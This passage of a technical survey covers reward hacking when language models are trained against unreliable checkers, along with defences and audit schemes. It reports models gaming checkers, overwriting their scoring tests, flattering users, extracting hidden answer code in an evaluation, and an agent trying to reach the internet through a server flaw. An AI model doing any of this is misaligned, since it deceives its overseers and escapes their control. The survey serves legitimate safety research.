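The name of the programming language caused a collapse. The models began to write something like a program, which they couldn't run, and invented its output, rather than just adding the word to an ordinary answer. The checker rewarded this every time, so the models unlearned the arithmetic. The same three patterns appeared in repeat runs with different random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters.

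### What predicts the damage

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the two words with a measure called conditional advantage. They sample responses from the untrained model, calculate each one's advantage from its true reward, and average the advantages of the responses that contain the trigger. A positive value means responses with the trigger tend to be better than average.

They then used about 60 different three-word phrases as triggers, one per training run. The untrained models already used each of these phrases in 5% to 15% of responses. Four of the runs with OLMo show the pattern:

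| Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases that went with good answers led to a plateau whether they were common or rare. Phrases that went with bad answers caused a collapse if common but did almost no harm if rare. The last two rows differ mainly in frequency, with the phrase that caused the collapse about twice as common as the other. This looks like the race in the worked example, where the model may learn to add correctly before the rarer phrase can spread.

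Gupta and Joshi summarise the finding as a rule that the loss follows conditional advantage times initial frequency. The rule is a rough guide that includes the two factors that matter, but the product doesn't rank the four runs correctly. The product for the harmless phrase is −0.008, which is between −0.017 for the collapse and +0.011 for one of the plateaus.

The trigger also did less harm when it worked less reliably. When the programming-language trigger worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models ignored the trigger and did nearly as well as with a perfect checker. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses true rewards, so it doesn't depend on how often the checker errs. A simpler explanation is that once real attempts at the task succeed more than half the time, they earn more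 reward than a trigger that works half the time.

J doesn't predict these outcomes. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept near misses on only one side of the correct answer, it made strictly fewer errors, so J was higher at the start. The models still ended up worse, probably because the reward now pushed them to guess consistently too high or too low. In another test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which put J close to zero, but training still succeeded after a delay. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to write answers whose language the identification program got wrong.

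The two predictive factors are hard to use in advance because developers must know the trigger to measure either one, and measuring conditional advantage also requires true rewards. The results also depend on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never produced the name of the programming language, so the error triggered by that name had no effect on it. However, the same model collapsed under most versions of the near-miss error, which had caused only a plateau in the other Qwen model.

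### Judges that accept empty answers

Language model judges make errors on their own that are similar to the ones Egashira and colleagues planted. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave judges responses with no content, such as a single symbol or a stock phrase for introducing reasoning. Llama-3-70B accepted these 80.6% of the time on average and GPT-4o 14.6%, and larger judges were not reliably better at rejecting them.

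A model can find such responses by itself during training. With one susceptible judge, 94% of the model's outputs became the same stock opening. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems with a judge that answered only yes or no. Five of ten runs collapsed, most of them into empty responses within about 170 steps. The runs differed only in their random seed, so chance probably determined whether the model came across an accepted empty response early enough.

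Huang and colleagues (2025) found that from about step 450, the model in training exploited a judge that writes out its reasoning, but it did not exploit one that only outputs a score. Resistance to deliberate attacks also doesn't reliably predict whether a model will exploit a checker during training. One model that scores individual reasoning steps withstood attacks that used its gradients to find weaknesses, yet a language model trained against it learned to raise its score without reasoning better.

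A few examples of cheating in earlier training can make cheating frequent enough at the start of reinforcement learning for a model to learn it. Khalifa and colleagues (2026) trained models in an environment where they could overwrite the tests that scored them. Two of eight models learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone, and their true reward stalled. Six models were first trained on example solutions, 1.2% of which involved cheating. Two of these six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to cheat even after training on these examples.

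### A checker that tests a proxy

A checker can also apply its test perfectly and still reward the wrong thing. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies puzzles in which some trains go east and others go west. The model has to find a rule that explains why, such as "trains with a red car go east". Many rules may be valid, so the checker only tests whether the model's output puts every train in the right group. A model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any rule.

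Helff and colleagues detect this by giving every train a new name and applying the same output again. A real rule still works, but a list of the old names fails. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker and one with the renaming check. With the original checker, observed and true reward rose together until about step 250. Observed reward then kept rising while true reward levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. With the renaming check, the gap stayed close to zero.

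Models already trained by other developers did the same on the hardest puzzles. GPT-5 mini used lists in none of 1,000 puzzles at low reasoning effort but in more than 80 at high effort, and GPT-5 nano used them in 74% of the hardest quarter. This fits the worked example, since a trigger has a larger lead when honest attempts rarely succeed.

Helff and colleagues say that producing lists is a failure specific to models trained with RLVR, because none of the other models produced any. This comparison is weaker evidence than the training experiment, because they had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models that had certainly gone through RLVR also produced no lists. The third, which had more RLVR than the otherwise similar 32-billion-parameter model, produced 13 lists.

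### Leaky tests that did little harm

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) found almost the opposite with ordinary programming tests. MBPP, a set of short programming problems, has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them every time. An extended version has about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 of the problems with each set of tests, using five random seeds and 400 steps. Zhang set the main comparison and the criterion for harm before running the experiment.

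Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the extended tests. On problems not used in training, scored with the extended tests, the model trained on the original tests did only 0.20 points worse than the one trained on the extended tests, and the gap was at most 0.75 points with 95% confidence. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, which is not a clear increase. Runs of 800 steps with two other models showed no clear increase either, although the statistical test for one of them could easily have missed a moderate rise.

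Only about half of these false positives were actually wrong programs. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, so Zhang concludes that the tests selected existing errors rather than teaching new ones.

The small difference on new MBPP problems is less reassuring than it seems, because training raised scores on them by only 2.3 to 2.9 points with either set of tests. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a quarter of that gain.

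### Why some errors spread and others don't

The biggest difference is probably how widely one trick works. A judge that accepts empty responses accepts them for every question, so a model that learns the trick on one question gets more reward on all the others. The same is true of the polite word and of listing trains by name. A leaky MBPP test accepts a program with a particular mistake on one problem, and learning to make that mistake doesn't help on other problems. Zhang examined the problem where false positives persisted longest and found 55 wrong programs, all different.

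Leaky tests also do little to push the model towards wrong programs, because GRPO gives a correct program and a wrong one in the same group the same advantage if both pass. Training favours wrong programs alone when no correct program in the group passes, which happened in about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed. By contrast, when the checker accepts an empty response to a difficult question, most of the honest attempts in the group fail, so the empty response receives most of the credit.

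The results may also depend on scale, since Zhang's models were small and the problems short. A stronger model might learn a general way to satisfy sparse tests that works on every problem. Zhang searched for signs of this and found none, but says the results don't extend to larger models.

### Defences tested during training

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models. (Alternating with a trusted checker, one of these defences, belongs to "Using scarce trusted feedback to correct an unreliable signal".)

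**Repaired tests.** Zhang's extended tests removed the 8.37-point inflation but improved performance on new problems by no more than the 0.20 points above. Repairing every set of tests may not be necessary. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. This count predicted fairly well which problems would produce false positives in training (a rank correlation of 0.80). Zhang estimates that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the false positives, but no one has tested this in a training run. Identifying the worst sets this way also requires a better set of tests to compare against.

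*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes looking for false positives before training by fuzzing the checker, which means feeding it many automatically varied inputs. Fuzzing can find errors that the untrained model rarely triggers. But Egashira and colleagues' evidence suggests that developers would still need to know how often the model triggers each error to judge which ones are dangerous.

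**Structural checks.** Helff and colleagues' renaming check worked because a valid rule can't depend on what the trains are called. Many tasks have no such property to test. The check also catches only one kind of exploit, since a long rule that identifies each eastbound train by its own combination of cars would still pass. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) addressed a different problem, in which training a model directly on scores for its reasoning steps lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 71% to 31%. They avoided this drop by using those scores only when every response in a group had the wrong final answer.

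**Hardened judges.** Li, Wu and Liu trained their judge to reject the kinds of text it had wrongly accepted. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and all eight collapses they had seen on two datasets disappeared. The median fell much less, from 168 to 40, so most of the benefit came from preventing the worst runs. A new search still found texts that the hardened judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. In the worked example, a trigger accepted 31% of the time wouldn't spread, but it could spread on questions that the model rarely answers correctly.

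**Reducing the credit for suspicious responses.** Wu and Tang (2026) found a pattern in a model's internal activations that accompanied cheating, and they reduced the advantage of responses that showed it. The share of responses in which the model cheated fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of programming problems it solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. The method requires developers to know what kind of cheating to look for.

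Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, need no examples of cheating, but their method works only for learned reward models. Such a model usually turns a response into a list of features and calculates the reward as a weighted sum of them. Ono and colleagues ask how far those weights would have to move before a response's advantage changed sign, and they trust the response less if a small change would do it. Each advantage A is multiplied by

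$$1 - \frac{\varepsilon\, d}{|A|},$$

where d is the distance between the response's features and the group's average, and ε is how far off the weights might be. With ε = 0.1 and an advantage of 0.5, a response at distance 1 keeps 80% of its advantage, while an unusual one at distance 4 keeps only 20%. In tests on summarisation and instruction following, this beat earlier methods in most settings. It offers less protection if the reward model is confidently wrong, because a trigger with a high enough score keeps most of its advantage.

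## Using scarce trusted feedback to correct an unreliable signal

Moya and colleagues proved that nobody can tell from an unreliable checker's verdicts alone which accepted responses are wrong. A person can find wrong ones by reading some of the responses, but careful reading is expensive, so developers have to decide how much trusted feedback to collect and where to use it. They can use it to estimate a checker's error rates through appeals or to learn about corrupt states from safe ones. They can also use it to replace, limit or audit the unreliable signal.

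### Verifying a few rewards in a bandit

*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies a strong attacker who can change any number of marks to any value between 0 and 1. The assistant can check the true mark in any round, but such checks are limited. Without them, no algorithm could learn against this attacker.

Their simplest algorithm, Secure-ETC (for "explore then commit"), has two phases:

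1. The assistant tries the styles and verifies every mark, until the chance that it has picked the wrong style as best is at most 1/T.
2. It uses that style for the rest of the run and ignores all further marks.

The attacker can't affect the first phase, and interfering in the second makes no difference. Suppose there are a million rounds and two styles with a reward gap of 0.1. If the assistant knows the size of the gap, a standard bound on chance errors shows that about 1,400 verified marks for each style are enough. The marks for both styles together cover about 0.3% of all rounds, and trying the weaker style loses about 140 units of reward. A run ten times as long needs about 17% more checks.

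In general, the expected number of checks and the regret on true rewards are of order

$$\sum_{a\neq a^*}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_a^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{a\neq a^*}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_a}.$$

The regret has the same order as with honest marks. Rangi and colleagues also prove that if the number of checks grows noticeably more slowly than log T, some attack makes the regret grow faster than log T. In an unlucky run, Secure-ETC may still be exploring when time runs out. A second algorithm, Secure-UCB, avoids this by mixing exploration with use of the best-looking style, and its bounds have the same order.

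These bounds depend heavily on the gap. With a gap of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the assistant needs 100 times as many checks, or about 276,000. If it can afford only B checks and the attacker has no limit, then for some set of styles the regret is at least of order

$$T\sqrt{K/B}.$$

This is almost the same as the rate for an assistant that may ask for only m marks and gets no others, because an attacker who can change every mark makes unverified marks as useless as missing ones. For the same reason, regret plus the number of checks must be at least on the order of T^(2/3) in the worst case, as in the handover game.

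Secure-ETC therefore replaces the unverified marks instead of correcting them. Unverified marks become useful again if the attacker has a limited budget C. Secure-BARBAR, an extension of BARBAR, first verifies B/K marks for each style. It then uses the verified averages to limit how far later, unverified marks can move its estimates. Suppose 5,000 verified marks for a style average 0.80 and the estimated gap is 0.1. If an attacker pushes the style's next average down to 0.30, the algorithm uses about 0.77 instead.

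Against a weak attacker, the part of the regret that comes from corruption is then of order

$$\min\left\{C,\; T/\sqrt{B}\right\},$$

leaving out K and logarithmic factors. The algorithm doesn't need to know C. With a million rounds and 10,000 checks, the second term is 10,000, which is a big improvement if C is 100,000. If C is only 1,000, though, the checks don't improve the bound at all, and the assistant would need to verify more than a million marks before they did. Verification is therefore most valuable against large attacks. For a strong attacker, Rangi and colleagues describe a similar method, but it works only if the learner knows C. They leave open the case where C is unknown, as well as the case where a check reveals only that a mark is false and not what it should have been.

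### Alternating with a trusted checker

Egashira and colleagues tested the language-model version of this idea on their arithmetic problems. Most training steps used a checker with a planted error, but steps at regular intervals used the perfect checker.

For the errors that had caused a plateau, one trusted step in ten was enough to keep true reward rising, along a curve more like that of delayed training. In a run of 500 steps with 256 responses each, this means checking 12,800 responses properly instead of 128,000. For the programming-language trigger, which had caused a collapse, one trusted step in ten slowed the collapse only slightly. Preventing it took trusted feedback on every second step, or 64,000 responses.

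In most cases the models kept including the trigger but also learned to do the arithmetic correctly. On the steps with the flawed checker, the share of wrong answers it accepted still rose to 100%. By then those steps taught the models nothing, as in the plateau, and only the trusted steps still changed them, which explains why learning was slow but went in the right direction.

The collapse is harder to prevent, probably because the flawed steps make the model unlearn the arithmetic before they stop having any effect. If only 1% of its responses are still correct, 96% of groups of four contain no correct response, so a trusted step teaches the model nothing from those groups either. If this explanation is right, trusted steps are most useful early in training, while the model still gives correct answers for them to reward. Egashira and colleagues spaced their trusted steps evenly, so they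 didn't test this.

### Checking some of a model's own answers

Some developers train models on questions without an answer key. The model answers each question several times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct. At first, the rewards can be much more accurate than these majority answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which, at the start of training, only 37% of the majority answers were correct but 92% of the rewards were. As with any wrong answer key, most wrong answers don't match a wrong majority answer, so they still correctly receive a zero.

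However, the method rewards agreement among a model's answers, which can increase even when the answers are wrong. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the observed reward kept rising. Every reward of this kind in that study eventually led to collapse when the training set was of normal size.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, asked whether true answers to 20% of the questions could prevent this. They first showed that wrong majority answers were the main cause, since training became stable when they removed the questions that had them. They then compared ways of choosing which questions to get true answers for.

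Their measure of a question's value is how much the true answer would change the advantages in its group. Let A be the list of advantages under the true answer and Ã the list under the majority answer. The corrective advantage gap is

$$\lVert A-\tilde A\rVert_2,$$

the square root of the sum of squared differences. Suppose five of eight responses give the same wrong answer, two are correct and one gives another wrong answer. The majority answer gives each correct response an advantage of −1.29, when it should be +1.73, and the gap for the whole group is 5.3. If none of the eight responses is correct, the true answer makes every advantage zero and the gap is 2.8. If the majority is right, the gap is zero and buying the answer is a waste of money.

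Nobody can calculate the gap without the true answer, so Wang and colleagues trained two small networks to predict it. These use the model's internal activations, the spread of its answers and the length of its responses. Their method, CARE, keeps the majority answers that look most reliable, buys true answers for the questions with the largest predicted gaps, and drops the remaining questions. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 model, in billions of parameters:

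| Source of the answer key | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority answers only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True answers for a random 20%, majority for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| True answers for the 20% with the largest actual gap, majority for the rest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True answers for all questions | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

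Random checks were no better than no checks, and training still collapsed. CARE came within one point of full supervision on the smallest and largest models, and within about four on the middle one. Wang and colleagues aim to use the best checkpoint from each run, so the scores may understate how bad the collapsing runs became.

Better targeting doesn't seem to explain all of this. A wrong label can be worse than no label, and CARE also drops doubtful questions, while the random method trains on every majority answer it didn't replace. When Wang and colleagues trained only on the random 20%, the result was better than when they trained on all the questions. On the smallest model, choosing by the actual gap did no better than choosing at random. Targeting does seem to help somewhat, since CARE got worse when they replaced its second network with a random choice.

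A check can also help without being fully reliable. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used a software tool to check answers before the vote. Only 25% to 39% of the answers the tool approved were correct, but giving them more weight still beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using the tool to exclude answers made results worse. In another study, a majority answer counted only if the Lean proof checker certified it, which takes one proof check per question instead of one per response. Average accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.6% using true answers.

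### How often to audit

Trusted feedback can also make a trick unprofitable. Suppose a trick earns 1 if nobody audits the response and loses L if an audit catches it, while honest work earns r on average. If developers audit each response with probability a, the trick earns on average

$$(1-a)\cdot 1 - a\cdot L = 1 - a(1+L).$$

This is less than r, so that the trick no longer pays, once

$$a > \frac{1-r}{1+L}.$$

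Suppose honest attempts at a question earn 0.5. If an audit only takes away the undeserved reward (L = 0), developers must audit more than half of all responses. If a response that gets caught loses 9 (L = 9), they need to audit just over 5%.

The required rate also falls as the model gets better at the task. With L = 0, it is 80% when honest attempts succeed 20% of the time and 10% when they succeed 90% of the time. This is another reason to use trusted feedback early and on hard questions.

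The calculation assumes that every audit recognises the trick. If an audit catches it only with probability d, the required audit rate is 1/d times as high. With r = 0.5, L = 0 and d = 0.2, the required rate would be 250%, so even auditing every response wouldn't be enough. The calculation also assumes that audits never punish honest work and that the model can't tell which responses developers will audit. Otherwise, the model could behave honestly on those responses and use the trick on the rest.

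Another assumption is that training responds to average reward, which isn't quite true of GRPO. If all eight responses in a group use the trick, and an audit catches one while the other seven earn 1, the caught response gets an advantage of −2.65 whether its reward is 0 or −9. This is because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the size of the penalty. A large penalty may therefore reduce the need for audits much less than the formula suggests, unless developers drop that division.

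Finally, the formula treats the trick and honest work as alternatives, but the models in Egashira and colleagues' experiments could do both. The untrained models got about a fifth of the sums right, so with L = 0 the formula requires trusted checks on about 80% of steps, yet checks on 50% prevented the collapse. A response with both the trigger and a correct answer earns 1 from either checker, so an audit that looks only at the answer encourages correct sums but leaves the trigger habit in place.

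### When a mistake is irreversible

Most of the guarantees so far allow the learner to make any mistake a few times. This fails when a mistake is permanent, such as deleting a customer's records, because a later audit can correct the mark but can't restore the records. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example. An agent gets a reward of 1 at every step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it enters a state, which Kosoy calls a trap, where it gets 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't find out safely, so every algorithm has regret proportional to the length of the run in at least one of them.

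Kosoy's remedy is an adviser. At any step, the agent can delegate, which means that the adviser acts in its place while the agent watches. The adviser must meet two conditions:

- It never takes an action that permanently reduces the value the agent can achieve.
- In every state, it takes an action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than some ε.

An adviser like this can be quite bad at the task. If no action leads to a trap, one that acts at random will do. Always delegating is therefore not a solution, and the agent has to learn from the adviser when it is safe to act alone. It starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the adviser's behaviour, and then repeats the following steps:

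1. It draws a hypothesis at random, according to how likely each one is, and plans the best policy for it.
2. Before each action in that plan, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the agent takes it. If not, the agent delegates.
3. It updates the probabilities from what it sees and removes any hypothesis that has become very unlikely.
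4. After a fixed number of steps, it draws again.

The check works because the adviser never enters a trap. Any action the adviser might take is therefore safe, provided the true hypothesis is still on the list. The agent also learns something about which hypothesis is true from each delegation, so it doesn't need to delegate often.

Let n = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent cares about. The total regret relative to the best policy is of order n^(3/4), and the number of delegations is typically of order n^(1/4). For n = 100 million, the regret is a million, or 0.01 per step, with 100 delegations. The regret figures leave out a factor that grows like N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, this factor is 1,000, and the regret bound is uninformative until n exceeds a trillion.

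*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), an earlier version, also allows corrupt states, in which neither the rewards nor the adviser is reliable. The agent must start outside these states. While it stays outside, the adviser must meet conditions much like those above and never take an action that could lead into a corrupt state. There must always be a nearly optimal action that is certain to keep the agent out. Any two hypotheses must agree on the reward in a situation that both consider uncorrupted. Under these conditions, the regret is still of order n^(3/4).

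This avoids the problem that caused Everitt and colleagues' suspicious agent to fail. The adviser never enters the shower and the household robot copies that caution, so the robot doesn't have to work out what the shower is really worth. But the result relies on an adviser who can recognise every corrupt state without entering it. Kosoy calls this requirement unrealistic for humans, and points out that it rules out using the model for an AI meant to prevent catastrophes, since the adviser would already have to know how to avoid them all.

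### Asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) compares the agent with its mentor and doesn't require the mentor to always be safe. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round.

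Small risks matter because the objective multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. Suppose the mentor never causes a catastrophe and the agent avoids one with probability 0.999 in each round. The agent's average loss is 0.001, which would count as a success in most bandit papers. But over 1,000 rounds, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the difference between the mentor's product and the agent's to approach zero. They also want the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero.

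The agent never sees a payoff, since in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. When it asks, it learns what the mentor would do, and the mentor's action is the one that counts. To get anything from these answers, it needs to apply them to other situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that using the mentor's action for situation x′ in situation x changes the payoff by at most

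$$L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert,$$

where L is a constant and the second factor is the distance between the situations. If the mentor approved a refund of £40, for instance, then approving £41 in a similar case should be almost as safe. The agent doesn't need to know L.

Even so, in general, for any algorithm that asks less and less often, there are problems in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn, the agent's regret and its rate of asking both approach zero as the run gets longer.

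Whether a class of rules is simple enough to learn depends on how freely an adversary can choose the situations. Suppose the mentor approves every refund below some fixed amount, which the agent doesn't know. If the agent has seen the mentor approve £40 and refuse £60, an adversary who picks exact amounts can send a claim for £50, then one for £55 or £45, and so on, always staying inside the range where the agent is unsure. The class of such rules isn't learnable against this adversary. It is learnable if the adversary can choose only a distribution that doesn't concentrate too much on any narrow range, because few claims then fall where the agent is unsure as that range shrinks. The class needs a finite Littlestone dimension in the first case, but only a finite VC dimension in the second.

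A guarantee that an agent will match its mentor does not rule out the mentor's failures. If the mentor would cause a catastrophe in half of all runs, the agent could do the same and still satisfy the guarantee.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops the requirement that the world be a simple, finite process. Its agent plans for bad possibilities among the explanations it considers plausible, and it does at least as well as its mentor. With a probability that the designers can set as high as they like, it also avoids causing any event, within a chosen class, that has never happened before. Nobody has to tell the agent which events are bad, but it avoids good unprecedented events too. The agent is idealised, and a computer could run it only if the set of possible explanations were very simple.

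## Which assumptions hold in AI training and deployment

The guarantees in this literature hold only if feedback fails in the way the theory assumes. The five most important assumptions are that missing feedback is flagged, that it is missing at random, that corruption is bounded, that errors don't depend on the policy, and that some feedback is trustworthy. No single guarantee needs all five, but companies that train and deploy language models run into exceptions to each.

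### Failures recorded as zeros

Work on monitored MDPs assumes a truthful monitor. Kazemipour and colleagues say this assumption rules out pathological cases, such as a monitor that always returns 0. A training program for language models can come close to that case if it records a 0 whenever the checker cannot judge a response.

Suppose, for example, that a checker stops any program that runs for more than ten seconds. The program may contain an endless loop, in which case 0 is the right score, or the machine may have been busy. Suppose four of eight programs are correct, and one of those four times out on a busy machine. With the right verdicts, GRPO gives each correct program an advantage of +1. If the timeout counts as a failure, the program that timed out gets −0.77 instead, so training makes a correct program less likely. If the trainer drops that program, the other three correct programs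 get +1.15 and the wrong ones get −0.87, so training still favors correct programs over wrong ones.

Responses cut off by the length limit raise a similar problem. Suppose a model can solve a question carefully or quickly. Careful solutions would be right 80% of the time, but the limit cuts off 30% of them, whether or not they were going to be right. Quick solutions are right 60% of the time and always fit. If cut-off responses count as failures, the average reward is 0.56 for careful solutions and 0.60 for quick ones, so training favours the worse method. Excluding cut-off responses raises the careful average to 0.80 and leaves the quick one at 0.60.

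Dropping cut-off responses isn't always better, because it also removes any pressure on the model to finish. Gupta and Joshi report that dropping them helps when the length limit is short but not when it is long, probably because a short limit cuts off many good solutions, while most responses that reach a long limit are no longer making progress. If users will face the same limit, an unfinished answer may be useless to them, in which case the true reward is 0 and no feedback is missing.

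Even when verdicts arrive, the model learns nothing from a group of responses that all get the same one, and Gupta and Joshi note that this is common even with a correct checker. With eight responses per question, about 66% of groups are unanimous if the model is right 5% or 95% of the time, compared with under 1% if it is right half the time. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out the unanimous groups, so the remaining groups come mostly from questions of medium difficulty.

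Developers can flag all of these cases because the training program can detect when it stopped a response and when a group was unanimous. An impossible task is harder to flag because it looks like a difficult one. OpenAI describes an example from a May 2026 training run in its technical report on a later security incident. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept working on it and at one point tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet through a flaw in a server that supplied software packages.

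When no honest attempt can pass a task, a score of 0 gives no information about how well the agent worked, and only an exploit can pass.

### User ratings and the sycophantic update

Missing feedback is easiest to handle when its absence doesn't depend on the quality of the response. Human reviews on a known schedule can meet this condition, but user ratings probably don't, because users decide whether to give them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model whose training included such ratings.

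OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that the company finished releasing on 25 April and began rolling back three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the use of memory and introduced fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses.

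A small calculation shows how adding a reward can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer wins once

$$0.4\,w > 0.2\,(1-w),$$

which means once w exceeds a third. Below that, the primary reward keeps the candid answer ahead.

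The ratings in the example favour flattery even if every user gives one, so they are a corrupted measure of what OpenAI wanted. Selective silence may have made matters worse, as in the earlier example where users satisfied with one reply were more likely to respond. But OpenAI doesn't report who rates or how often, so nobody outside the company can tell how much selective silence contributed. Weighting the ratings by response rates would correct for silence but leave the preference for flattery in place. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, which addresses what the ratings measure but not who supplies them.

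Before releasing the update, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared measures that included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results looked good. But ratings were also part of the training reward, so the test shared a bias with the signal it was meant to check. Adding more users would have made the result more precise without removing that bias. Automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those that OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy.

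Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to block releases on the basis of testers' judgements even when the metrics are good. It also plans an early test in which users can volunteer to give direct feedback, but volunteers' opinions may not represent those of other users.

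### What a 5% error rate does to a guarantee

Suppose an automatic grader is wrong on 5% of a million training episodes, each worth at most 1. The total corruption C is then 50,000, while √T is only 1,000. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the main kinds of bound from the earlier sections come out as follows:

| Main terms of the bound | Bound on total loss | Bound per episode |
|---|---|---|
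| √T + C | 51,000 | 0.051 |
| KC, with ten actions | 500,000 | 0.5 |
| d√T + dC, with 20 features | 1,020,000 | No guarantee |
| C√T | 50,000,000 | No guarantee |

Even the best of these bounds allows a loss of about 0.05 per episode, and longer training hardly lowers it. Over 100 million episodes with the same error rate, C is five million and √T is 10,000, so the bound per episode falls only from 0.051 to 0.0501. The lower bounds of order C mean that no algorithm can remove this loss in the worst case.

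For C to stay as small as √T, the grader could err on at most 0.1% of a million episodes, or 0.01% of 100 million. Establishing an error rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 careful audits that find no errors.

C is much larger than 50,000 under some definitions, because that number counts only the verdicts the grader actually gave. Lykouris and colleagues' budget also covers actions the learner didn't take, which for a language model means every possible response. If a judge would accept an empty response to any question, C is a million by that definition, even if the model never produces one.

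However, the bound is far too pessimistic if the errors are random. If a grader misjudges 5% of correct responses and 5% of wrong ones at random, J is 0.9, and in the simplest theory learning is only somewhat slower. The steady loss of 0.05 arises when the errors occur where they do the most damage. A developer who knows only that a grader is 95% accurate can't tell which case applies.

### Errors that depend on the policy

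A guarantee against a strong adversary holds even when errors depend on what the learner does, as long as their total stays within C. But developers estimate C from the errors they see now, and that estimate may be too low if the model makes the grader err more often as it learns. Corrections for known error rates fail more easily, because they assume that errors depend only on whether a response is correct.

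Gupta and Joshi cite several measurements that contradict this assumption:

- In one study, a judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. Under a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that didn't deserve credit rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend under a strong judge.
- One judge without an answer key rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.
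- Thirteen leading models exploited script-based graders at rates from 0% to 22.3%. A grader's error rate therefore depends on which model it is grading.
- A checker's failures on eight responses to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. For estimating the failure rate, eight verdicts with that correlation are worth only about 1.7 independent ones.

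When researchers planted eight biases in judges, models learned to exploit six, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two.

The problem also affects the measurement of leading models. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts:

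| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

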